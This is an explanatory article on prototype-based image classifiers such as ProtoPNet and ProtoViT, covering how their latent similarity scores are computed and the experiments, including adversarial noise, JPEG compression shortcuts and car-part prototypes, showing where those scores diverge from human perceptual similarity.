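# Latent similarity and human perceptual similarity in case-based image models

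## How does a case-based image model decide that two images are alike?

A case-based image model is a classifier that labels a new picture by comparing it with pictures, or parts of pictures, kept from its training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it can return the species name and, as evidence, a stored photograph or a stored detail, such as a striped head, that it scored as similar. Researchers built these models because most neural networks return a label without a reason that people can inspect. The method imitates how human experts work. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the best-known model of this kind, likens it to a radiologist comparing a suspected tumour with typical tumour images.

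Latent similarity is a number that the model computes from the lists of numbers representing two images. Perceptual similarity is a person's judgement of how alike the two images look. An explanation by example depends on the two agreeing, and most of the research on the subject is about how often they do.

### Images as vectors

Every case-based image model starts with a backbone, a neural network that turns an image's pixels into one or more vectors (ordered lists of numbers). A vector with 128 entries marks a point in a 128-dimensional space. All the points a backbone can produce make up its latent space, or embedding space. Training adjusts the backbone until images of the same class tend to land near one another, and the model then treats closeness in that space as similarity.

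Closeness can be defined in several ways. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two measures can rank the same candidates differently. For example, if the stored vector is (1, 0), the new vector (0.9, 0.3) is closer to it than (0.5, 0) by Euclidean distance, with a squared distance of 0.10 against 0.25. By cosine similarity, (0.5, 0) is closer, with a score of 1 against 0.95.

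Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024) compared fourteen models in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* and found that about half used Euclidean distance, while the rest used cosine similarity or more elaborate measures. They warn that Euclidean distance loses meaning as the number of dimensions grows, because all points end up far from one another. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report better accuracy with cosine similarity in five different designs in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*. Which training image counts as most similar therefore depends on the measure the model's designers chose.

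### Voting by nearest neighbours

The simplest case-based model, a nearest-neighbour classifier, stores the vector of every training image. To label a new image, it finds the *k* closest stored vectors and picks the most common class among them. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested eight values of *k* between 1 and 51. It also points out that errors in the stored labels carry over into the vote. As the stored collection grows, a given picture of a sheep is more likely to be close to a mislabelled one.

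*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) extended the idea to every layer of a network. At each layer, the method finds the 75 nearest training points by cosine similarity. For each candidate label, it counts how many of those neighbours carry a different label and compares that count with the counts for a set of held-out images. It predicts the label whose count looks least unusual. The method was about as accurate as the plain network, scoring 90.9% against 90.6% on pictures of house numbers.

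Their more relevant claim is that people can easily understand the neighbours because the neighbours are themselves images. Anyone can look at a photograph, but that does not mean they can see why it was the nearest. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) raises a related doubt. k-nearest-neighbour classifiers have a reputation as "self-interpretable" because they identify the training data behind each decision, but when the data have many dimensions, the neighbours may themselves be too complex for a person to interpret.

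### ProtoPNet

A comparison of whole images is coarse evidence, since two photographs can be neighbours because of the bird, the branch or the sky. ProtoPNet, a network designed by Chen and colleagues, compares parts of images instead, and most experiments on the gap between latent and perceptual similarity use it. Its designers trained it mainly on Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 (CUB), a data set of photographs of 200 bird species.

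The backbone converts a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each of the 49 vectors represents one region of the photograph, and both the region and its vector are called a patch. The network also has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species, which are vectors of the same length as a patch vector. It measures the distance from every prototype to every patch, 98,000 distances per photograph, and converts each distance into a similarity score.

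The 49 scores for one prototype form a small grid called an activation map. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph and overlaying it in colour produces a heatmap of where the match is strong. The network uses only the highest of the 49 scores in its decision. In one worked example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The highest score does not include the position of the match, so a head prototype can add to the sum by matching a part of the image that isn't a head.

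Finally, the network multiplies each prototype's score by a weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one of the species' prototypes with a score of 6.499 and the wing matched another with 4.392. At a weight of 1, these matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker total. On cropped CUB photographs, the network's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary network on the same backbone, and with some backbones it was slightly higher.

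The conversion from distance to score follows a short formula:

score = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d is the squared Euclidean distance between patch and prototype, log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Sources disagree about the squaring. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, print the formula with the plain distance. The original paper squares it, and so do the later restatements by Li and colleagues and by Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*. The difference is large enough to matter to anyone who wants to read a score back into a distance, as these values for ε = 0.0001 show:

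| Plain distance | Squared distance d | Score with d squared (original) | Score with plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 9.21 | 9.21 |

The score rises steeply as d approaches zero. Over the middle of the table, each tenfold drop in d adds about 2.3 points, and going from d = 0.01 to an exact match doubles the score. When d is large, the score flattens out towards zero, so it barely differs between a patch that is fairly unlike a prototype and one that is wholly unlike it. Hoffmann and colleagues call a score of 4 or more very high in practice, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.019 or less in the original formula.

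The formula takes two vectors and returns one number, with no term for colour, shape, texture or any other visible property. If the backbone has encoded plumage colour in some of the vectors' entries, colour will affect the score, but any encoded feature that no person would notice will affect it just as much. A score of 6.499 for a woodpecker's head doesn't show which kind of feature produced it.

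### What training rewards

Whether closeness in latent space has a visible meaning therefore depends on how training arranges that space. ProtoPNet is trained in three stages, which engineers may repeat.

The first stage of training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to minimise the sum of three terms. The first is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second, the cluster term, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its own species, averaged over all the images. Lowering it pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right species. The third, the separation term, is the same average calculated with the prototypes of all the other species, with the sign reversed, so lowering it pushes patches away from those prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues, who reused the original settings, gave the separation term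 a tenth of the weight of the cluster term.

The only human input to training is the species name attached to each photograph. Nobody marks the beaks or wings or judges which patches look alike. A feature that separates species lowers the training loss whether or not a person could see it, while a feature that any person would see but that two species share does little to lower it.

Up to this point, a prototype is a vector that corresponds to no actual picture. The next stage, prototype projection, replaces it with the vector of the nearest patch from any training image of the prototype's class. The network can then display the training photograph each prototype comes from. Only a prototype's source patch, or one with an identical vector, can reach the maximum score of 9.21.

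Overwriting the prototypes could change the classifier's predictions, but Chen and colleagues proved that an image's predicted label stays the same if projection moves the prototypes only a short way and the image's two highest class totals are far enough apart. The required gap is large. With ten prototypes per class, their expression gives a gap of between 13.9 and 16.2 points, more than the woodpecker's head and wing contributed together. The theorem also covers only the predicted label. Before projection, a prototype may have scored well on a range of patches that look quite different from one another, and projection picks one of them to represent them all.

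The last stage keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and adjusts the class weights, pushing the negative ones towards zero. Chen and colleagues did this because they wanted fewer explanations such as "it is this species because it lacks the marks of that one".

To show a prototype to a user, the software runs the prototype's source photograph through the network, enlarges the activation map, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest activation. In a 224-by-224 photograph, the rectangle covers at least about 2,500 pixels. It is a reconstruction made after the comparison, so it may not show what the network compared.

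Chen and colleagues take a high score to mean that some patch of the image has "a similar concept" to the prototype. They support this by examining the patches nearest to particular prototypes. All the patches around one prototype showed heads of black-footed albatrosses, all those around another showed the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and they write that the pattern holds in general. Prototypes whose neighbours came from a mixture of species usually showed background, and the software can remove these prototypes automatically. This is reasonable evidence that patches close together in the latent space often look alike. But Chen and colleagues judged the likeness themselves from example images, without counting failures or asking outside viewers.

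### Perceptual similarity

Researchers measure human perceptual similarity by asking people to compare images. They may ask for a numerical rating of how alike two images are, or have people arrange many images so that similar ones lie close together. In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three images and chooses the one least like the others, which implies that the remaining two are the most alike. With forced choices like this, people don't have to decide what a similarity rating of "6 out of 10" means.

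Human similarity judgements do not reduce to a fixed quantity that a model could match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty through older work. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity has no single definition, because things can be compared in so many ways. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a distance in a space. He had found that human judgements depend on context and are asymmetric, so people may find A more like B than B is like A, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky partly restored the spatial view in 1986 by showing that distances can fit human judgements very well if each dimension has a weight that changes with the context.

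Born and colleagues give an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context the odd one out is ambiguous, because the cart is a vehicle like the canoe, but its picture also contains an animal, like the dog's. When a picture of a deer was added as context, the human choice was the canoe. The team then trained models to predict such choices from the vectors of existing image networks. With vectors from DINOv2, one of these networks, a fixed adjustment predicted 59.0% of the choices, and an adjustment that varied with the context picture predicted 65.7%. Each trial had a single participant, so some of the remaining error may come from differences between people rather than a fault in the models.

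ProtoPNet does not shift attention in this way. Its distance weights every entry of the vector equally in every comparison, and the score for a given patch and prototype is the same whatever else is in view. A person looking at the same pair may attend to the colour of the throat on one occasion and to the pose on the next. Any claim that the network "agrees with people" about a pair therefore means that its score matches people's answer to a particular question in a particular setting.

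### The two-way condition

The required agreement, as Hoffmann and colleagues state it, is that two image patches look similar to a ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human. For a network, "look similar" can only mean that the similarity score is high.

Their argument starts from a user who compares a displayed prototype with a patch of the new image and is meant to see why one counted as evidence for the other. People often justify decisions to each other this way, but it works only if the listener and the speaker find the two things alike for the same reasons. If the network's reasons differ from the user's, the user has to look for them in the latent vectors, which are the output of a convolutional network and which nobody can read. The researchers also ask that an explanation be credible, meaning that it matches what the model computed, however simple and pleasing it is.

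The argument requires the network and the viewer to match patches for the same reasons, but the condition only requires them to agree on which patches are alike. Suppose a network matches two wing patches because both are the same blue, and a viewer agrees that they look alike because both show the same barring. This pair meets the condition, yet the viewer has misunderstood the network. The condition also treats similarity as a yes-or-no matter, although both the network's score and human judgement come in degrees. It is best read as a minimum, since a network that often violates it cannot be explained by showing its matches, and one that satisfies it may still mislead viewers.

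The claim that a network scores two patches as similar if and only if people see them as similar combines two claims, and either can hold without the other. A network that gave every pair of patches a low score would never match patches that look different to people, but it would miss all the pairs that look alike. One that gave every pair a high score would have the opposite fault. Real networks are less extreme, but different features of their design make each claim less likely to hold.

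Two images can get a high similarity score without looking alike if the backbone maps different-looking things to the same place in latent space. Training permits this whenever those things support the same label. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) gives the example of one prototype that represents both the sun and a dog, which is more likely when engineers push a model to use few prototypes. Projection would tie such a prototype to one photograph, perhaps of the dog. A user with a new picture would then see a patch of bright sky matched to a dog with a high score.

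The reverse claim, that a visible likeness implies a high score, fails when the backbone separates things that look the same. Papernot and McDaniel explain that a small change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers of a network, until the final vector is very different. The separation term also deliberately pushes apart the patches of different species, and many of the 200 species in CUB are hard for a layperson to tell apart. The heads of a clay-colored sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow may well look alike to a layperson, but the gap between 3.954 and 1.447 is what the network was designed to produce. An ornithologist might also see a difference between the heads, so whether this pair counts as a failure depends on the viewer.

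Users are more likely to notice a high score between patches that look nothing alike than a low score between patches that look the same. The display contains only the strongest matches, so users see the first kind of failure, which will at least puzzle them, but not the second. For the same reason, a study that shows people the matches a network reports can test only whether high scores go with visible likeness. To test whether images that look alike get high scores, a study has to start with pairs that people already accept as alike, such as an image and a barely altered copy of it, and check their scores.

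## Can small changes to an image break the agreement between network and viewer?

Hoffmann and colleagues found counterexamples to both halves of the two-way condition. They altered photographs until a ProtoPNet gave a high score to a match between a bird's head and a bird's stomach, which look unlike. They also gave a network a compressed photograph and then the uncompressed original, and got a low score between patches that look the same.

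For each experiment they trained ProtoPNet on CUB with three convolutional backbones, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, using the settings of Chen and colleagues. In the head-on-stomach experiment, the networks labelled 75.75%, 79.58% and 76.39% of the test photographs correctly, respectively. Chen and colleagues had reported similar accuracy, 79.2% for ResNet-34 and 78.0% for VGG-19, so poor training doesn't explain the failures.

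### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

The experiment starts with a test photograph of a bird that the network labels correctly and a prototype that matches it strongly in a sensible place, such as a picture of a head that matches the bird's head. The researchers then pick another place in the photograph, such as the stomach, and search for a faint change to the pixels that moves the match there.

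The search maximises the prototype's average score over the patches at the new place minus its average score over the patches where it originally matched. Suppose a head prototype scores 5 on the head and 1 on the stomach, so the difference starts at −4. If the noise lowers the head score to 2 and raises the stomach score to 6, the difference becomes +4. This difference doesn't include class totals, so the search is not aimed at changing the predicted species.

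To raise the quantity, Hoffmann and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a common method for making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. For each pixel, the software calculates whether a higher or lower value would increase the quantity and shifts the value by 2/255 in that direction. It repeats this 40 times, keeping each value within 8/255 of where it started. Ordinary image files store colour values from 0 to 255, so this limit is 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The researchers added noise only to the regions relevant to the two scores.

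In the published examples, the network matches a head prototype to the head in the photograph before noise is added. Afterwards it matches the same prototype to the stomach, and in one example the stomach scores higher than the head did originally. The researchers describe the noise as imperceptible to people, though they didn't test this on viewers. All of the altered photographs kept their correct labels.

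The labels stay the same because a match counts equally wherever it falls. For example, a score of 5 on the stomach adds as much to the species total as a score of 5 on the head. Monitoring only the network's accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem.

### How often the match moved

To measure how common the problem is, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 200 test photographs at random from those the network labelled correctly. For each photograph, they took the five prototypes with the highest scores and tried to move each one's match to a different patch. An attempt succeeded if the prototype ended up with a higher score at the new patch than at the old one, and a photograph counted as a success if at least one of its five attempts worked. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. They give no rate for VGG-19.

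This criterion is much looser than "head on stomach". It counts a move to any other patch, including an adjacent one, which in a 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel photograph is 32 pixels away and may still show part of the head. Because the criterion only compares the two scores with each other, a weak match at the new patch counts as a success if the noise has pushed the old match even lower. Only one of the five attempts has to succeed. The 99.5% is therefore the share of photographs in which faint noise can move at least one of the five strongest matches to another patch. The share in which it can produce a high score between a head and a stomach could be much lower.

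### Adversarial training as a remedy

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which engineers add crafted noise to the training images and train the network to label them correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version that calculates the noise in one step, with the same limit of 8/255, and trained for ten passes over the data. They point out that this was not guaranteed to help, because adversarial training protects labels and the head-on-stomach noise doesn't change the label.

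| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy under noise aimed at the label | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The success rate fell by about two thirds, but the noise could still move a match in about three photographs out of ten, and the networks lost around 20 points of accuracy on clean photographs. A bird classifier that is wrong two times in five is a poor replacement for the original. Some of the improvement may also come from the sample, because the researchers tested each network on photographs that it labelled correctly, and a less accurate network probably gets mainly the easy ones right.

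### A weakness of neural networks in general

The fourth column of the table affects what we can conclude from the head-on-stomach experiment. When the researchers used noise of the same strength to change the label, the standard networks labeled every test photograph incorrectly. If 8/255 per pixel is enough to change the label of every photograph, it is unsurprising that it can also move a match.

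The weakness comes from the backbone, and classifiers without prototypes share it. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined an ordinary classifier that predicts from the average of its patch vectors, using noise crafted to make it label an image as a sombrero. The noise flipped the predictions of particular patches, rather than shifting all patches evenly, until enough of them pointed to "sombrero" to outweigh the others in the average. A ProtoPNet computes its patch vectors with the same kind of backbone, so noise that can move a patch vector towards the sombrero class can presumably move one towards a head prototype.

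Hoffmann and colleagues concede that their adversarial result is "not overly surprising" and claim novelty only for applying adversarial noise to an explanation mechanism. The result still matters because the main argument for these models is that a person can check a decision by looking at the matches. The experiment showed that someone who wants to mislead the viewer can change the matches while the label stays correct.

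The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary use, though, because someone with full access to the network has to compute this kind of noise for each photograph. Random noise is a fairer model of a poor camera. *OPAL* (2026), which introduced a newer prototype-based classifier, measured how often a prototype stays attached to the same annotated body part when random noise is added to CUB photographs. Its classifier scored 75.9, the second-best result among the models compared. If a perfect score is 100, even random noise detaches some prototypes from the body part they had matched.

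### The JPEG experiment

JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and strong compression leaves faint traces called artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the 200 species in CUB and compressed their training photographs at 20% quality, leaving the other species' photographs unchanged. This imitates a data set assembled from several sources, one of which supplied compressed files for some classes.

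After training, they took the species whose training photographs had been compressed and compressed test photographs of them in the same way. For each compressed photograph the network labelled correctly, they noted the prototype with the highest score, then compared that score with the same prototype's score on the uncompressed original. The two pictures look almost the same to a person, so a network that meets the two-way condition should give them similar scores.

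In the published examples, the scores dropped sharply when the artefacts were gone. A uniform drop would have done little harm, since the user would still see the same prototypes in the same order. To check for this, the researchers plotted the 75 highest-scoring prototypes for one photograph per backbone. The top few prototypes for the compressed copy were generally not the top few for the original, so a user could get two different explanations for what looks like one photograph.

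The researchers give no average for the drop in score, and they describe the additional examples in their appendix as successful ones. The firmest evidence is the accuracy on the whole test set, in the second and third rows of this table:

| Training photographs | Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 75.75% | 79.58% | 76.39% |
| 100 species compressed | Same 100 species compressed | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
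| 100 species compressed | Unaltered | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |
| Random compression of any species | Unaltered | 76.32% | 77.70% | 76.30% |
| Random compression of any species | Same 100 species compressed | 74.70% | 76.58% | 74.59% |

ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 80.19% to 44.75% on test photographs without artefacts. The photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the other half of the species. If the two halves have about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the affected half fell by about 71 percentage points, to at most 29%.

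### A learned shortcut

The table also suggests why this happened. The networks trained on partly compressed data scored 2.6 to 4.7 points higher on the matching test set than the ordinary networks did on unaltered photographs, even though compression discards detail and should make birds harder to tell apart. In this data set, compression also helped to identify the species, because photographs with artefacts all came from one set of 100 species and photographs without them came from the other 100. A clean photograph of a species from the compressed half therefore resembled photographs from the wrong half in this respect.

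Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the subject of the picture. The JPEG experiment rewarded the network for separating compressed from clean photographs, so the low scores may reflect that training more than a general difference between how networks and people see. To tell these explanations apart, a study has to vary the correlation between compression and class while keeping everything else the same.

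Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, did this on a much larger data set, ImageNet. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each class. Each training image received its class's setting with some probability, and otherwise a random one. They varied this probability from 0%, where compression was unrelated to class, to 100%, where every image in a class had the same setting, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data.

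They then measured how far compression interfered with a nearest-neighbour classifier in the resulting latent space. In one test, a new image shared its compression setting only with stored images of its own class. In the other, it shared its setting only with stored images of the wrong classes. A latent space that ignores compression would give the same accuracy in both tests. The gap between the two accuracies widened as the link between compression and class grew stronger. With no link, a classifier trained to predict the compression setting from the latent vectors did little better than chance.

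Accuracy followed the same pattern as in the JPEG experiment on birds. When class and compression were strongly linked in the training set, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images compressed by the same scheme. Weak links caused no noticeable drop. Hoffmann and colleagues had linked compression completely to species, so the size of their effect is a poor guide to how a ProtoPNet would behave if its training photographs had all been processed the same way.

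Stojnić and colleagues also followed the compression signal through the layers of the ResNet-50. Early layers detected it in every version of the network. In the deeper layers, the signal weakened in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept growing in the network trained with a strong link. Whether a compression artefact reaches ProtoPNet's comparison therefore depends on whether training led the deeper layers to preserve it.

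Weaker links between class and compression exist in ordinary data sets. Stojnić and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. It was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression and other processing. Subject can also be linked to camera settings. In a large set of captioned web images, photographs of birds and of kitchens had different distributions of exposure times. The JPEG experiment therefore exaggerates a pattern that occurs without deliberate manipulation.

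Even if the network learned a shortcut from its training data, ProtoPNet's explanations are still misleading. In the JPEG experiment, the artefacts strongly affected the label, but the display showed only birds and bird parts. Hoffmann and colleagues make this point, and it holds whether the network learned the shortcut from a rigged data set or a natural one. The shortcut explanation does weaken the broader interpretation that the network's similarity differs from human similarity even when training gives it no reason to.

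### Repair by random compression

To break the link, Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks in which every training photograph, whatever its species, had a 50% chance of being compressed at 20% quality. The difference in accuracy between clean and partly compressed test sets shrank from 31–36 points to less than 2 (last two rows of the table). The scores of the top prototypes also became much less erratic, although the problem did not disappear.

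The researchers say that both of their remedies reduce accuracy, but by very different amounts. On unaltered photographs, random compression left ResNet-18 0.57 points more accurate than the ordinary network and VGG-19 0.09 points less accurate. Only ResNet-34 lost a noticeable amount, 1.88 points. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Accuracy looks lower than the 80% to 82% of the shortcut networks, but those networks had a clue that no real photograph would provide.

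Random compression is limited in a different way, because it removes a shortcut that engineers already know about. If they know that some classes came from a compressed source, they could reprocess the files instead. Experiments by Stojnić and colleagues suggest that wider protection may be possible. Training with blurred images reduced sensitivity to processing but did little about traces of the camera, while combining blurring with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced sensitivity to both by a large factor. They also trained an additional layer on top of finished networks to remove information about JPEG settings. This reduced sensitivity to other kinds of trace as well, with little or no loss of accuracy. For bird species that differ mainly in colour, however, training a network to disregard colour could do more harm than good.

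### What the researchers claim

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but say they don't dispute the general usefulness of prototypes. They think ProtoPNets usually give decisions that people can understand, but that the analogy with human reasoning fails in certain cases. They consider the JPEG result the more important one for practitioners, whose images may differ in lighting, zoom, equipment or motion blur.

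They also think flaws in an explanation are easy to catch with birds, because anyone can see that a stomach is not a head. They worry more about medical images, where people may not be able to tell whether a match makes sense. They suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound would cause the same problem as JPEG artefacts, but they did not test this.

Later evaluations have turned the experiments into routine measurements. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) test a model's stability by altering an image and recording how far each prototype's best match moves and how much its score and its rank among the prototypes change. They make mild alterations, raising brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifting the hue slightly, adding 5% noise, blurring lightly and compressing at 90% quality. The JPEG experiment compressed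 far more heavily, at 20% quality. They apply all the alterations at once, which produces a realistic bad photograph, but the test cannot show which alteration moved a match.

### Crafted noise on transformer backbones

All three backbones in the 2021 experiments were convolutional networks. Many newer models use vision transformers, which split an image into patches and update each patch's vector using all the others at every layer. Schlinge and colleagues left transformers for later work, but other researchers have tested how these models respond to crafted noise.

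Small changes to an image also shift the patch vectors of transformers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares the vectors of the same patches in clean and altered images, layer by layer. In the first three layers, the noise affected only a small share of the neurons. Its effect spread from the fourth to the ninth layer, reaching 30% to 40% of the neurons by one measure. A network that compares patches at the end of such a backbone would therefore receive altered vectors.

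Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested how small changes to an image affect matches in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They take the prototype with the highest score on a photograph and craft noise to lower that score, changing only pixels outside the rectangle that the model displays as the match. They then measure how much of the score disappears, how far the rectangle moves (the percentage by which the old and new rectangles fail to overlap) and how much accuracy the model loses. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) reported results for several models, three of which use transformers, in *ProtoQuant*.

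| Model | Backbone | Loss of score | Shift of rectangle | Accuracy before and after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Convolutional | 23.70% | 24.00% | 76.40% to 68.20% |
| ProtoViT | Transformer | 2.92% | 21.68% | 85.40% to 82.80% |
| InfoDisent | Transformer | 0.11% | 0.37% | 83.66% to 67.21% |
| ProtoQuant | Transformer | 0.07% | 20.30% | 85.21% to 84.86% |

ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a transformer, kept nearly all of its top score, while ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its own. But ProtoViT's rectangle moved almost as far as ProtoPNet's, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to inaccurate methods of drawing the match. InfoDisent's results were the reverse of those in the head-on-stomach experiment. Its strongest match hardly changed in score or position, but its accuracy fell by more than 16 points.

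These numbers call for caution, partly because Janusz and colleagues designed ProtoQuant, the model that does best on most measures. Five of the six entries in their ProtoPNet row also match those for ProtoTree, a different network, which looks like a copying error. The noise is designed only to weaken the top match, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could move a ProtoViT's match to a chosen place, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with ProtoPNet.

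### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes and kept the test photographs the same. They trained ProtoViT to recognise the 200 species in CUB, using three transformer backbones of different sizes. A ProtoViT prototype has up to four patch vectors. Its score is the sum of their cosine similarities with the matching patches of the new image, so a prototype with four patches can score at most 4.

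ProtoViT has a projection stage like ProtoPNet's, but Baniecki and Biecek took the nearest patches from a different set of images. They passed 8,144 photographs of cars through the finished bird network, found the part of a car photograph with the highest similarity to each bird prototype, and overwrote the prototype with that part's vectors. They then retrained the last layer, which holds the class weights, to adapt it to the new prototypes.

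They repeated the procedure with 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of bird that they had not found in CUB, among them the king penguin, the bald eagle and the magpie. Each accuracy is the average of five runs:

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

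With car prototypes, the two larger networks lost only 2.5 and 1.5 points of accuracy, while the smallest lost 6.7. The method of choosing the car parts mattered, because accuracy fell to between 68.6% and 77.1% when Baniecki and Biecek assigned cars to bird species at random and ran the normal projection stage on them. They compare the best car version's 85.7% with the 85.8% that ProtoViT's designers published for the same backbone. Their own unaltered network, which reached 87.2%, is the fairer baseline, but the loss is small either way.

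If birds of different species have different patterns of similarity to 2,000 prototypes in latent space, the last layer can learn which pattern belongs to which species, whatever the prototypes depict. In the same way, a surveyor can work out a position from its distances to several landmarks, and any landmarks will do if they are far enough apart. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the displayed prototypes mean anything to a person.

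The patch nearest to a given vector may also be far from it, because every collection of images has a nearest patch. ProtoPNet's projection stage displays a bird of the right species because engineers search only photographs of that species, so the match doesn't show that the latent space is well organised. To learn about the latent space, a user would need to know how near the nearest patch is and what else lies at a similar distance.

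The car matches visibly resembled the birds. A prototype that responded to black wings was replaced with one from black car doors, and another matched orange plumage to orange paintwork. In a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the network matched the eye to a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. It identified lazuli buntings mainly by matching blue feathers to blue cars. These pairs suggest that closeness in this latent space follows colour and simple shapes, even across subjects as different as birds and cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading much into such pairs, because people who look for a resemblance tend to find one. They did not ask viewers to judge the matches.

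The paper concludes that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the researchers had full control of the model and changed it deliberately, and a network with the usual projection stage would still show patches of the correct species. The paper also reports no test with random vectors in place of the prototypes. If random vectors did as well as car parts, the last layer would account for all of the network's performance. If they did much worse, the visible resemblance between the bird and car patches would account for some of it. The manipulation also doesn't apply to models without a projection stage, such as PIP-Net.

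The version with other birds is more worrying as a way to mislead people. Anyone would notice a headlight in the explanation for an auklet, but a layperson shown a small patch of dark feathers from a magpie would have little reason to suspect that the species isn't in the data set. With the two larger backbones, accuracy would also be less than 2 points below normal.

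## How much do colour, shape and texture each contribute to a match?

When Baniecki and Biecek swapped bird prototypes for parts of cars, the network matched blue feathers to blue paintwork. Colour is the obvious reason, but a wing and a car door may also share a smooth surface or a curved edge. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) test which property a match depends on by altering one visual property of a photograph, such as its hue, and measuring how far the similarity score falls. A large drop means the match depended on that property.

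Like Hoffmann and colleagues, Nauta and colleagues alter photographs, but to explain matches rather than break them. Their method uses only the network's scores, so it should work with any model that compares images with prototypes. They tested it on a ProtoPNet.

### Five alterations

One of their prototypes shows part of a white pelican. If it matches a new photograph of a pelican, the network may have compared the white of the neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's outline. To tell such possibilities apart, Nauta and colleagues drew up a list of properties from research on human vision and on how people read charts. They left out position, size and angle because they expected a convolutional network to be insensitive to them. They also left out overall brightness, since people recognise objects in most levels of daylight. Five properties remained:

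| Property | What the software does to the photograph | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Shifts the hue of every pixel | 0.1 |
| Saturation | Blends the photograph with a grey copy of itself | 0.7 |
| Contrast | Blends every pixel with the photograph's average grey | 0.45 |
| Shape | Displaces pixels along a sine wave, both horizontally and vertically | Not stated |
| Texture | Applies non-local means denoising | Filter strength 4 |

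A hue setting of 0.1 shifts colours a tenth of the way around the colour circle, enough to turn a blue bird purple. Non-local means denoising replaces each pixel with an average of pixels with similar surroundings. This smooths away fine patterns, such as speckled feathers, but mostly preserves strong outlines.

The software passes the original photograph and each altered copy through the network and records the score between the prototype and one patch. It keeps the patch in the same location each time. Otherwise the network would again pick the highest of its 49 scores, and if the match moved from the head to the wing, the software would be comparing two different parts of the bird.

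The local importance score is the original similarity score minus the altered one. For example, if a prototype scores 5 on a patch, 2 after the hue shift and 4.8 after the warping, the importance of hue is 3 and that of shape is 0.2. The importance score is negative if the alteration brings the patch closer to the prototype.

### From one photograph to a whole prototype

A local score explains one match in one photograph. With 2,000 prototypes and five properties, each photograph has 10,000 local scores, too many to read. Nauta and colleagues therefore also calculate global importance scores, which summarise how much each property matters for each prototype across all 5,994 training photographs.

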